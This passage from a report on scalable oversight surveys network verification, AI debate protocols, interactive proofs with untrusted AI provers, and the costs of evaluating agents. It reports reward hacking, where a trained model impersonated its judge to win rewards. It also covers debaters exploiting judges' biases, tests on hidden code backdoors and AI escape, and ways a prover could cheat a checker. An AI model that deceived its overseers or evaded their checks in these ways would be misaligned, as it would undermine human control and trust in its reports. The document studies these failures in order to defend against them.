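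Developers can also train a network to be easy to verify, by rewarding it during training for having tight bounds. Ladner and colleagues report that one network trained this way correctly labeled 83.5 percent of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. For 66.0 percent of the test pictures, α,β-CROWN could prove that changing the color values by up to 2/255 each would not change the network's correct answer. Another network, trained to resist changes of up to 8/255, labeled 57.2 percent correctly, with proofs for 35.5 percent. Ordinary training produces networks that label more than 95 percent correctly, so the loss of accuracy is large.

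A slightly more capable network can be much harder to check. Widening the first network raised its accuracy from 83.5 to 85.4 percent, but the share of pictures on which the verifier ran out of time rose from 6.6 to 14.3 percent, and the share with proofs fell from 66.0 to 60.3 percent. For changes of up to 8/255, widening the network made almost no difference to the timeouts. Across six networks that each classify a picture in a fraction of a second, the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems after 1,000 seconds each, a total of about 35 days of computing without an answer.

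Making a network easier to verify may reduce accuracy more in language models than in other networks. One method is to limit how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this limit weakens the selective attention that transformers depend on, and that the resulting guarantees are too weak to justify the loss.

A more practical option is to verify a small network that screens what goes into or comes out of a large one. The competition includes two such networks, each with a single layer of 128 hidden units. One helps recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the small network classifies. To allow for different wordings, researchers generate variations of a sentence and draw the smallest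 box in 30-dimensional space that contains them all. The verifier has 20 seconds to prove that the network gives every point in the box the right label. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, so a wording that nobody generated could land outside the box.

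## Debate between two AIs before a weaker judge

A judge who can't understand a network's parameters may still be able to follow an argument about its output. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human, who decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Debate has become one of the main approaches to scalable oversight, which aims to let a weaker overseer accurately judge the work of a stronger AI.

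Both debaters see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The debate is zero-sum. In an example about where to go on vacation, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each debater raises only the point most likely to win, instead of listing considerations like beaches, weather and prices, so the judge follows a single line of argument through a potentially enormous tree of points and counterpoints.

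The judging happens during training. Afterwards a company can use the trained system's answers without holding a debate for each one, which spreads the human judges' work over every later use. A model that has learned to predict human verdicts can also judge most of the training debates.

### Why a quick judge can settle hard questions

Working alone, a polynomial-time judge can settle problems in P. If one AI supplies a certificate, the judge can settle problems in NP. If a second AI may then reply, the judge can settle problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, because the answer then depends on whether the first AI can make a statement that no reply from the second defeats. Irving and colleagues showed that with polynomially many turns of debate, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE.

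The proof uses the standard fact that every PSPACE problem is equivalent to asking who wins some game that has polynomially many moves and a result that is quick to check. The debaters play that game. If the answer is "yes", Alice has a winning strategy, and if it is "no", Bob has one. The strategy may be exponentially long, as in Hex, but the judge sees only the moves of one game and checks who won.

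Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2^100. Alice states a total and a count for each half of the range. The judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After 100 rounds a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done 100 additions and one test, although the range contains about 10^30 numbers.

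Halving also works on the system of 20 components with 10^20 joint states. Bob claims that some run reaches a forbidden state and names the state halfway through that run. Alice picks the half she says can't happen, Bob names the state at its midpoint, and they repeat this until only one transition is left, which takes at most 67 halvings. The judge then checks whether the design allows that transition.

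But an honest Alice has to know which half is impossible, and finding that out may require searching all the states. The 2018 theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. It limits the judge's work but not the total computing needed for verification, which includes the debaters' computing.

### What the judge reads in one debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate about a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a program. Alice wrote the code and Bob reviews it.

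Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function on that input step by step to show that the value is right. Bob disputes one step, a call to a software library, claiming that the library doesn't behave as Alice says. Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob answers that the version running in production differs from the documented one. The judge settles the debate by looking up the version number.

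Suppose the pull request has 4,000 lines and a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour. A full review takes ten hours, while the judge in the debate reads five short statements and looks up one fact, which might take five minutes. If the pull request were ten times as long, a full review would take 100 hours, but the debate would need only three or four more exchanges, provided the debaters can halve the disputed part each time.

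Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little a judge has to read in theory. They treat a calculation as a circuit of simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the two inputs to that operation and its output. For a circuit with s operations, that comes to at most

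$\log_2(s) + 3$

bits. A trillion operations need about 43 bits, and a circuit ten times as large needs only three or four more. The growth exponent for the judge's reading is therefore close to zero. Alice's transcript, however, is as long as the whole calculation.

The saving depends on Bob. If Bob overlooks a bug, the judge never hears about it.

### What debate assumes

The debaters have to be about equally able. If one is much stronger, it may be able to tell lies that the other can't refute. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same network for both roles. This makes the debaters equal but also gives them the same blind spots, a problem AI reviewers already have.

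At least one debater also has to argue well for the truth. Nobody assigns a debater to lie, and both may defend the same answer. Irving and colleagues hope that training will lead both to be honest, since a debater who lies gives the other an easy way to win. But they also describe how training could cycle. Both debaters could become honest and lose the skill of exposing lies because they no longer need it. One could then start lying again and win for a while.

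Both of these depend on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as something to test in each setting. In their own test, two AI debaters saw the whole picture of a handwritten digit. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge identified 59.4 percent of the digits from six random pixels and 88.9 percent from six that the debaters chose. But the debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, whereas in most real disputes they can misdescribe the evidence.

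The judge needs some ability too. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and if that tendency is strong enough, the honest debater loses no matter how good the argument is.

### Writing out the whole argument

A debate is of little use if the honest side needs unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the task is. To judge a contract drafted by an AI, a person would read the same number of sentences whether it had ten pages or a thousand.

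In the basic method, one AI, Alice, writes out the reasoning in steps small enough for a person to judge. The other, Bob, points to a wrong step, and the judge looks only at that. Bob can find the error by redoing each step, which takes about as much work as writing it, so he never needs a clever search. Two debaters are needed because the best-known theorems about trusting a single prover fail when answers depend on an oracle such as human judgment.

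However, the complete human-checkable argument has to exist. In the pull-request example, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the human-checkable argument can be far too long for an AI to produce even when the AI's own version is short. If its length were the square of the length of the AI's version, a million-step argument would grow to a trillion steps. The person would still read almost none of it, but the growth exponent for computing would be 2.

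Recursive debate avoids this by expanding only the part in dispute, as in the pull-request example. It has a different weakness.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-896 is prime. A standard test shows within moments that it isn't, but doesn't reveal either factor. Alice then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. To win, he has to identify a range that contains a factor, then the tenth of that range that contains it, and so on down to a single number. That amounts to factoring RSA-896, which took about 30 GPU-years. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, but can make the argument without knowing.

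This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* after running many debates between people. A dishonest debater splits a question that both sides can answer into subclaims that neither can check. In the RSA example, the judge could ignore Alice's argument and run the primality test, but most fields have no such test.

Letting Bob win by saying "there is a mistake somewhere" doesn't help, because he could say the same about a correct argument. Guessing doesn't help much either, because with six rounds and ten subclaims in each round, a critic would find a single hidden flaw in only one debate out of a million. Relying on guesses would therefore save the judge little work compared with reading all million pieces of the argument. Obfuscation can thus bring back all the review work that debate was supposed to avoid.

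### Asking the critic for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Bob only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show that an estimate is wrong. The protocol works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes". Alice earns a small reward if a random draw using Bob's probability matches Alice's answer.
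2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random using those probabilities and works out what it implies for the question. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, Alice gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, Alice loses it.
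5. Alice picks one subclaim to continue with, and the process repeats with Bob's probability for that subclaim. The rewards get larger each round.
6. In the last round a person judges the remaining claim directly, and that verdict replaces the random draw.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and both sides can only guess which. Bob can say that the original claim is certainly false and that each subclaim has a 90 percent chance of being true. These estimates are consistent because Bob also says that exactly one subclaim is false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate was off by only 0.1. If Alice hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing from the deception.

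An honest Alice can win only if the argument is stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, for some fairly small ρ. For example, the claim might be that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4 in this case, however many studies there are.

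A proof with ten steps that all have to hold is much less stable. Each step could be 90 percent likely to be right while the whole proof is certain to be wrong, as in the example of the ten subclaims. For such a proof, ρ is 10, and it rises with the number of steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and has a stable way of splitting the question, Alice can get at least a certain average reward whatever Bob does. They also prove that for any strategy Alice might use, a Bob with only moderately more computing can limit Alice's average reward to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions Alice answers correctly. Training that reaches the right equilibrium should therefore produce correct answers to nearly all the questions. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so the verdict in any particular debate could still be wrong.

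The second result doesn't require stability. When an argument is unstable, the protocol errs toward rejecting it, even if both debaters know it is correct. This rules out many arguments that depend on every link in a long chain, including much of mathematics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest. The protocol also rejects correct arguments if Alice can't answer the subclaims they rest on.

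Stability also determines how much checking the method saves. With ten subclaims per round and six rounds, a full review covers a million pieces. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. If ρ is 4, that is about 4,000 debates, each ending in one small human judgment. As rounds are added, the number of debates grows as roughly the 0.6 power of the number of pieces. If ρ is 10, the exponent is 1 and the method saves no checking.

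The bound on Bob's computing rises more than eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so each round can have only a few subclaims. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs one by repeatedly correcting Bob's estimates against the true answers. Nobody would have those answers in practice, so training would have to find such a Bob some other way.

The first version of the paper, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning how likely one subclaim is given the answers to others. The corrected version, from July 2026, uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. Three researchers who are now coauthors found and fixed the error.

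### Experiments with people and AI judges

Early experiments gave mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2022, short debates failed to help people answer reading-comprehension questions. In 2023 and 2024, debate did better than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. But the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, and some of debate's advantage may have come from quoting useful passages. In a 2024 experiment where the judge could see everything, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

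Carro and colleagues had 507 people judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote at most 600 words between them, or about three minutes of reading. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy made no significant difference. Debate corrected some people's false beliefs, which is encouraging, but guessing between the two answers would have scored 50 percent.

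Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3 percent. That also multiplies the human time spent on each question.

AI judges gained less from reading the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

Debaters can also exploit the judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges wrote 196 explanations for debates in which one side used an argument designed around a bias. They sided with that debater 62 percent of the time.

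In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate beat consultancy for three of five pairs of models, including the most capable ones. In those three pairs the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said.

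In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also largely stopped checking solutions themselves when a critic took part. One judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, reached 67–82 percent of its correct verdicts by checking the solution when there was no critic, but only 16–31 percent when there was one.

In these experiments, further rebuttals added almost nothing to the benefit of a single critique. This kind of checking therefore takes little work, since it needs only one answer, one critique and one verdict. But in theory, debate gets its power from long exchanges. An answer followed by one critique corresponds only to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether debate can settle the much harder questions in PSPACE.

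### When the debaters outgrow the judge

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees grows. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or catch a "Houdini". They measured general ability by Elo rating, on which a 400-point lead means winning about ten times out of eleven. They fitted lines relating each model's general rating to its skill in each role, then used those lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed.

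| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behavior in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, so two checks that each succeed 80 percent of the time both succeed only 64 percent of the time. Success generally falls further as the capability gap widens. Debate has the highest success rate in the table, but a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

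The trends within the games are more informative. In debate, more capable judges did better on most of the question sets, while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them, presumably because their opponents had improved too. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained much more from general ability than Guards did, but mainly because their backdoors worked more often. The working backdoors were no better hidden. The models were prompted to deceive in every case, and models that had learned to deceive in training might behave differently.

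*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested a growing gap between debater and judge more directly by training the debaters. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, using verdicts from a fixed, weaker model as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 60 percent of the way through training, nearly all its solutions included text impersonating the judge or the critic, and its accuracy was falling while its rewards rose.

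Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with a critic, 72.6 percent without one, and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the true answers. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. That stability matters more in practice than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its chain of thought and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. With one critique, its verdicts were now less reliable than before. Adding a rebuttal had made no difference with the stronger judge, but with the weaker one it brought the trained model's accuracy almost back to what it had been with the stronger judge and one critique.

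This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring how much extra effort a wider gap requires, and the extra effort was one more short statement per debate. Other burdens were larger. Debate training needed more steps to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. The researchers also had to limit critiques to 150 words, because in early runs without a limit the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. They think debate training probably teaches models to fool the judge by default. The word limit prevents this, but it may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error.

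None of these experiments shows how fast the effort needed for accurate judgment grows with capability. Engels and colleagues kept the procedure fixed and measured how often the Guard won. If success falls as the capability gap grows, keeping it constant would take more effort, but their results don't show how much more, or whether any amount would be enough. Kenton and colleagues varied the effort, but they used only two strengths of judge and at most three turns, on problems whose final answers a program can check. To calculate a growth exponent, researchers would also have to hold the judge's accuracy fixed as the debaters improve.

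## Proofs from a single untrusted AI

Debate depends on a second AI that can find the first one's mistakes and is willing to report them. An interactive proof needs only one AI, a powerful prover that nobody has to trust. The prover makes a claim, and a weak verifier tests it with random questions. If the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier. If it is false, the verifier will very probably reject it, whatever answers the prover gives.

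### Random numbers in place of a critic

Suppose the verifier asks the prover how many settings of two yes-or-no facts, a and b, make "a or b" true. The right answer is three, but the prover claims four. The verifier could try all four settings, but 100 facts have about 10^30 settings.

The verifier first turns the condition into arithmetic. If true counts as 1 and false as 0, the expression a + b − ab is 1 when "a or b" is true and 0 when it isn't. The prover now claims that the expression's values over the four settings add up to 4. All the arithmetic wraps around at 101, as hours do at 12 on a clock.

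1. The verifier asks for the sum over both values of b, written as a formula in a. The true formula is a + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To defend its claim, the prover has to send a false formula, such as 2a + 1, whose values add up to 4.
2. The verifier picks a random number for a, say 7. The true formula gives 8 and the false one gives 15. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so only one choice in 101 would have hidden the lie.
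3. The prover now has to defend 15. The verifier asks for the expression with a = 7, written as a formula in b. The true formula is 7 − 6b, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 8, so the prover has to lie again, perhaps with 7 + b.
4. The verifier picks a random number for b, say 20, and calculates the original expression at a = 7 and b = 20. The result is −113, which wraps around to 89. The prover's formula gives 27, so the verifier rejects the claim.

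The verifier fails to catch the lie at most 2 times in 101. With 100 facts, the verifier would use a prime much larger than 101, go through 100 rounds, and calculate the expression once. When two AIs debate how many primes there are in a range, the honest one has to know which half the other miscounted. Here nobody has to know where the error is, because it persists to the last step for almost any random number.

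Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE, published in 1992, shows that a polynomial-time verifier can settle every problem in PSPACE with polynomially many rounds of interaction. Debate can settle the same class of problems. Shamir's prover may need unlimited computing power, but Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum later designed interactive proofs in which the honest prover needs only polynomial time. For calculations with a regular structure, their verifier's work grows with the length of the input and the longest chain of dependent steps. If a trillion operations run in 1,000 parallel layers, that chain has only 1,000 steps.

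### Why human judgment breaks the method

In the last step of the example, the verifier calculated the expression at a = 7 and b = 20, although a and b stand for facts, which can only be 0 or 1. This is possible with an algebraic expression but not with a person's judgment. A physician can judge whether someone with a certain symptom is fit to work, but the question has no meaning if the symptom's value is 7.

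Complexity theorists model a source like the physician, a database or the web as an oracle, which a program can query but not inspect. A result relativizes if it still holds when everyone involved can query the same arbitrary oracle. The result for debate relativizes, but IP = PSPACE doesn't. As Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) note in *How to Avoid Debate*, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute holds that an interactive proof has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

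No protocol can avoid this for every computation. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, studied an oracle that gives random but fixed answers. They proved that, for any t, checking some t-step computations takes at least roughly t oracle queries. This holds even if the verifier can question the prover over many rounds and only has to guard against cheating by provers with limited computing power.

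Suppose a computation sends an oracle 1,000 yes-or-no queries and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. A dishonest prover changes one answer and does everything else correctly. Its messages are exactly what an honest prover would send if the oracle had really given that answer, so the verifier can catch the lie only by sending the oracle that query itself. A verifier that checks 100 of the queries has a 10 percent chance of catching the lie, and a 90 percent chance requires checking 900.

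For such computations, the growth exponent for oracle queries is 1, and the checking ratio is very high if the AI system uses little compute to guess answers that the verifier has to get from a physician.

### Conclusions that survive some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by covering only some computations. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

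Suppose an AI system judges the cause of each of a million insurance claims and reports the most common one. If the leading cause is far enough ahead that 10,000 wrong judgments couldn't change the result, ε is 1 percent. To report the wrong cause, the system must have falsified more than 10,000 judgments. If an expert checks 100 judgments at random, the chance of missing every false one is 37 percent. It drops to 13 percent with 200 checks and to less than one in a million with 1,400. These numbers would be the same for a billion claims if ε were still 1 percent.

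The prover must not be able to change its answers once it knows which ones the expert will check. In one of the protocols, the prover first combines all its queries and answers into a hash tree and sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the whole list. It then sends a short cryptographic proof that the reported result follows from the answers on that list. After receiving both, the verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, asks to see them, and puts the same queries to the expert. For ε = 1 percent, that is 200 queries. A false claim passes at most half the time, so ten repetitions reduce the risk to about one in a thousand.

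The table lists the resources that each of the four protocols needs, leaving out logarithmic factors and the extra resources needed for higher confidence. The original computation has an input of length n and makes ℓ oracle queries, and its longest chain of dependent steps has length D. If some queries depend on earlier answers, the queries fall into d successive levels.

| Setting | Verifier's oracle queries | Verifier's time | Rounds | Cryptography |
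|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no query depends on an earlier answer | $1/\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon \ell D + 1/\varepsilon + n$ | $D$ | None |
| Robust, queries may depend on earlier answers | $d/\varepsilon$ | $d(\varepsilon \ell D + 1/\varepsilon + n)$ | $dD$ | None |
| Robust, queries may depend on earlier answers | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon + n$ | Constant | Hash functions |
| Oracle is a low-degree polynomial | 1 | $n$ | $\log n$ | A lattice problem |

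The first two protocols withstand a prover with unlimited computing power. The other two are secure only if the prover can't break the cryptography.

Without cryptography, the verifier needs more computing time. For a computation with a million queries, a chain of 100 steps and ε at 1 percent, the term εℓD is a million, so the verifier saves expert time but not much computing. It can reduce the computing by using more expert time. A computation that tolerates 1 percent wrong answers also tolerates 0.01 percent, and with ε at 0.01 percent the verifier makes about 10,000 queries and εℓD falls to 10,000.

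The last protocol doesn't need robustness. If the oracle's answers all lie on a polynomial, a false set of answers differs from the true one almost everywhere, so one random query is enough. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but someone trustworthy then has to calculate its values at points outside the database. Nobody has shown that human judgment has this structure.

### Restoring the model to a saved state

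A company that runs an AI system on its own computers doesn't need a hash tree to stop the system from adapting its answers to earlier questions. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the verifier saves the model's state and restores it before each question.

The model first runs the computation and prepares a long encoded record of every step, including the oracle's answers. The verifier saves the model's state, requests one symbol of the record, then restores the saved state and requests another. Restoring the state prevents the model from using an earlier question to adjust a later answer. Each answer can depend only on the saved state and the current question, as if the model had written out the whole record in advance. The verifier uses these answers to check the calculation, then checks a sample of the recorded oracle answers by sending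 the same queries to the oracle.

The guarantee fails if the model can store anything outside the saved state. An agent that can write to a file on another server could leave itself a note about the previous question. The saved state also has to include any random numbers the model will use.

With ε at 1 percent, one run takes 180 oracle queries, and a false claim passes with probability at most one third. Thirteen runs take 2,340 queries and bring that probability below one in a million. The verifier's computing time grows with the length of the input and output and with 1/ε, but hardly at all with the size of the computation. An honest prover's time is proportional to the size of the computation.

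These figures exclude a preprocessing step, in which the verifier reads the full description of the computation and stores a version of it. This takes at least roughly as long as running the computation once. Guan and colleagues explain that such a step is unavoidable in general, because two computations that differ in a single operation can give different outputs. The verifier can reuse the stored version for every later input. If preprocessing takes 20 times as long as one run, spreading it over 1,000 runs adds only 2 percent to the time for each, but for a job done once, repeating the computation would be faster. Computations with a short, repetitive description don't need this step.

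Doing without cryptography also avoids relying on assumptions that new mathematical results could undermine. Guan and colleagues cite a preprint that builds on the AI-discovered results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If those results hold, the preprint gives a subexponential-time algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, whose difficulty many encryption systems rely on. The algorithm wouldn't be an attack on hash functions, but the possibility makes cryptographic assumptions a riskier basis for checking AI systems that are good at mathematics. Rewinding is also faster for the prover, which ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast when Guan and colleagues adapted Flock, a leading cryptographic proof system, to use rewinding instead.

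### What the experiment measured

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on handwritten digits. Their oracle was a classifier like the judge in the 2018 debate experiment. The computation queried the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one picture and checked whether most of its guesses matched a proposed digit. The number of queries ranged from 256 to 2^26 (about 67 million).

The table gives medians over about 50 pictures. The last two columns compare the verifier's and the prover's time with the time needed to run the computation directly.

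| Queries in the computation | Verifier's queries | Direct time | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976 times as long | 4,809 times as long |
| 65,536 | 76 | 14.9 microseconds | 46 times | 117 times |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 0.95 milliseconds | 1.17 times | 61 times |
| 16.8 million | 78 | 3.8 milliseconds | 0.39 times | 59 times |
| 67 million | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 times | 59 times |

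About 76 queries were enough at every size to keep the chance of accepting a false claim below one in a trillion, because the median ε stayed between 0.30 and 0.32.

The verifier saved computing time only above about seven million queries. From the smallest computation to the largest, the time for direct computation grew about 240,000-fold and the verifier's time about fourfold, so the verifier's time grew roughly as the direct time raised to the power 0.12. That exponent would rise toward 0.5 at larger sizes, because the data this verifier reads grows with the square root of the record's length.

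Someone also has to pay for the prover's time. At the largest size, producing the answer with its proof took 59 times as long as producing the answer alone. But the researchers had stored the classifier's answers in advance, so each query took less than a billionth of a second. If a query took a millisecond, the 67 million queries would take more than 18 hours, and the prover's extra work, which took 0.9 seconds in the experiment, would hardly matter. The verifier's 80 queries would take less than a tenth of a second.

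The experiment provides little evidence about realistic oversight. Guan and colleagues point out that for a simple majority vote, the verifier could ignore the prover and sample about as many views itself. The protocol is useful only if the computation does something more complicated with the answers or uses them to choose later queries. They also picked pictures for which the computation was robust, and they did not count the work of saving and restoring the prover, which for a large AI model means copying its state before every question.

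### Signed answers and long-running agents

A verifier does not need robustness if the oracle signs its answers. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* by Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), an AI system assesses from medical records whether an employee is fit to work at heights. A physician answers the medical questions that come up and digitally signs each question and answer. The prover then gives the employer a short proof that the conclusion follows from properly signed answers, without revealing the records. The prover would have to forge a signature to change even one answer.

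The employer has to trust the physician to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key secret. Signatures also don't save the physician time. If the assessment raises 500 questions, the physician has to answer all 500.

*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) extends both approaches to AI systems that work over a long period. The prover keeps a short proof of everything done so far and updates it after each step, without storing or repeating the earlier steps. If the oracle signs its answers, anyone can check the proof without querying the oracle.

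Without signatures, the verifier needs a secret key that hides which answers it will check. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that a short, fixed public check that uses few queries can't generally replace the key, even for a majority vote. The computation also has to be robust at every point someone wants to check, which a robust final answer doesn't guarantee. For example, one wrong answer along the way might change a file an agent writes but leave its overall conclusion sound.

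### Which agent work fits

These proofs are best suited to large jobs that follow a fixed procedure and combine many small judgments. An agent might screen 200,000 research abstracts against set criteria, use the results to choose follow-up questions for each group of papers, and report which treatment has the most support. If that treatment leads by a wide margin, an expert would need to check only a few hundred judgments. Preprocessing would be worthwhile if a company ran the same procedure every month.

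The method doesn't suit work that a single mistake can ruin. Chen and colleagues introduce the problem with a legal contract in which every passage has to be right, but a conclusion that depends on every passage isn't robust. If one clause in a 1,000-clause contract is bad, checking 180 clauses at random finds it only 18 percent of the time.

They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer. That makes each judgment more reliable, but it doesn't reduce the number of queries needed to check the contract. If 100 people judge each clause of a 1,000-clause contract, there are 100,000 answers, and about 50 false ones are enough to pass a bad clause. That is one answer in 2,000, and the fraction stays the same however many people judge each clause, so the verifier would need thousands of queries. Many safety questions have the same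 form, such as whether any action in an agent's log was harmful.

The verifier also has to know exactly which computation it wants. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem how to handle tasks that nobody knows how to do. An instruction such as "fix this bug" doesn't define a computation. A company could instead define a grading procedure, such as a long list of questions about the repaired code, and have the prover show that it followed the procedure. If the procedure were flawed, a bad repair could still pass with a valid proof.

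Human judgment also differs from the theory's oracle, which always gives the same answer to the same question. People's answers vary, and even an honest AI system will sometimes predict them incorrectly. If its predictions are right 99 percent of the time, it will pass all 180 spot checks only about one time in six. A verifier could allow a few mismatches, but would then need more checks to distinguish an honest model's errors from a dishonest one's, and the published guarantees don't cover that case.

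## What it costs to test a model before release

Most work that companies give to AI agents doesn't meet the conditions for an interactive proof. Before releasing a model, companies and outside evaluators therefore give it many tasks and count how often it succeeds, fails or misbehaves. Testers pay for each run, so anyone can compare the prices of this kind of checking.

### The price of one round

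The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs AI agents through standard tests under the same conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, an average of $1.84 per run. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects the prices of this and many other tests, some of which are far more expensive.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Cost of one agent's full pass |
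|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handle an airline's customer service requests | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix 50 problems in real software | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Answer questions that require web searches and other tools | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 machine learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduce 20 machine learning papers | about $9,500 |

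The ranges are wide partly because an agent is a model plus the software around it, and that software affects how many tokens the model uses. In one set of experiments, costs differed 33-fold between setups on identical tasks. Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better result. On GAIA, one agent scored 28.5 percent for $2,828 and another scored 57.6 percent for $1,686. Testers who try several setups to find the most a model can do have to pay for each one.

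PaperBench reports the cost of trying to reproduce a research paper separately from the cost of grading the attempt. An agent built on OpenAI's o1 model spends about $400 per paper. A cheaper model then grades the attempt against a detailed list of criteria for $66, a checking ratio of about 0.17. If o1 did the grading, it would cost about $830 per paper, and the ratio would be about 2.1. OpenAI also made a cheaper version that grades the code without running it. Each attempt costs about $200 and each grading $10, but code that looks right can still fail to reproduce the paper's results.

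All these prices are for a single run, and agents' results vary from run to run. On one customer service benchmark, an agent scored 60 percent on a single run but only 25 percent when it had to succeed on all eight runs of a task. Running everything eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

Testers also have to check the tests. An agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks in their original form. On two other benchmarks, about 40 percent of runs hit an error in the test environment. The leaderboard's organizers stopped adding new models for a time to work on reliability.

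### Dropping tasks to save money

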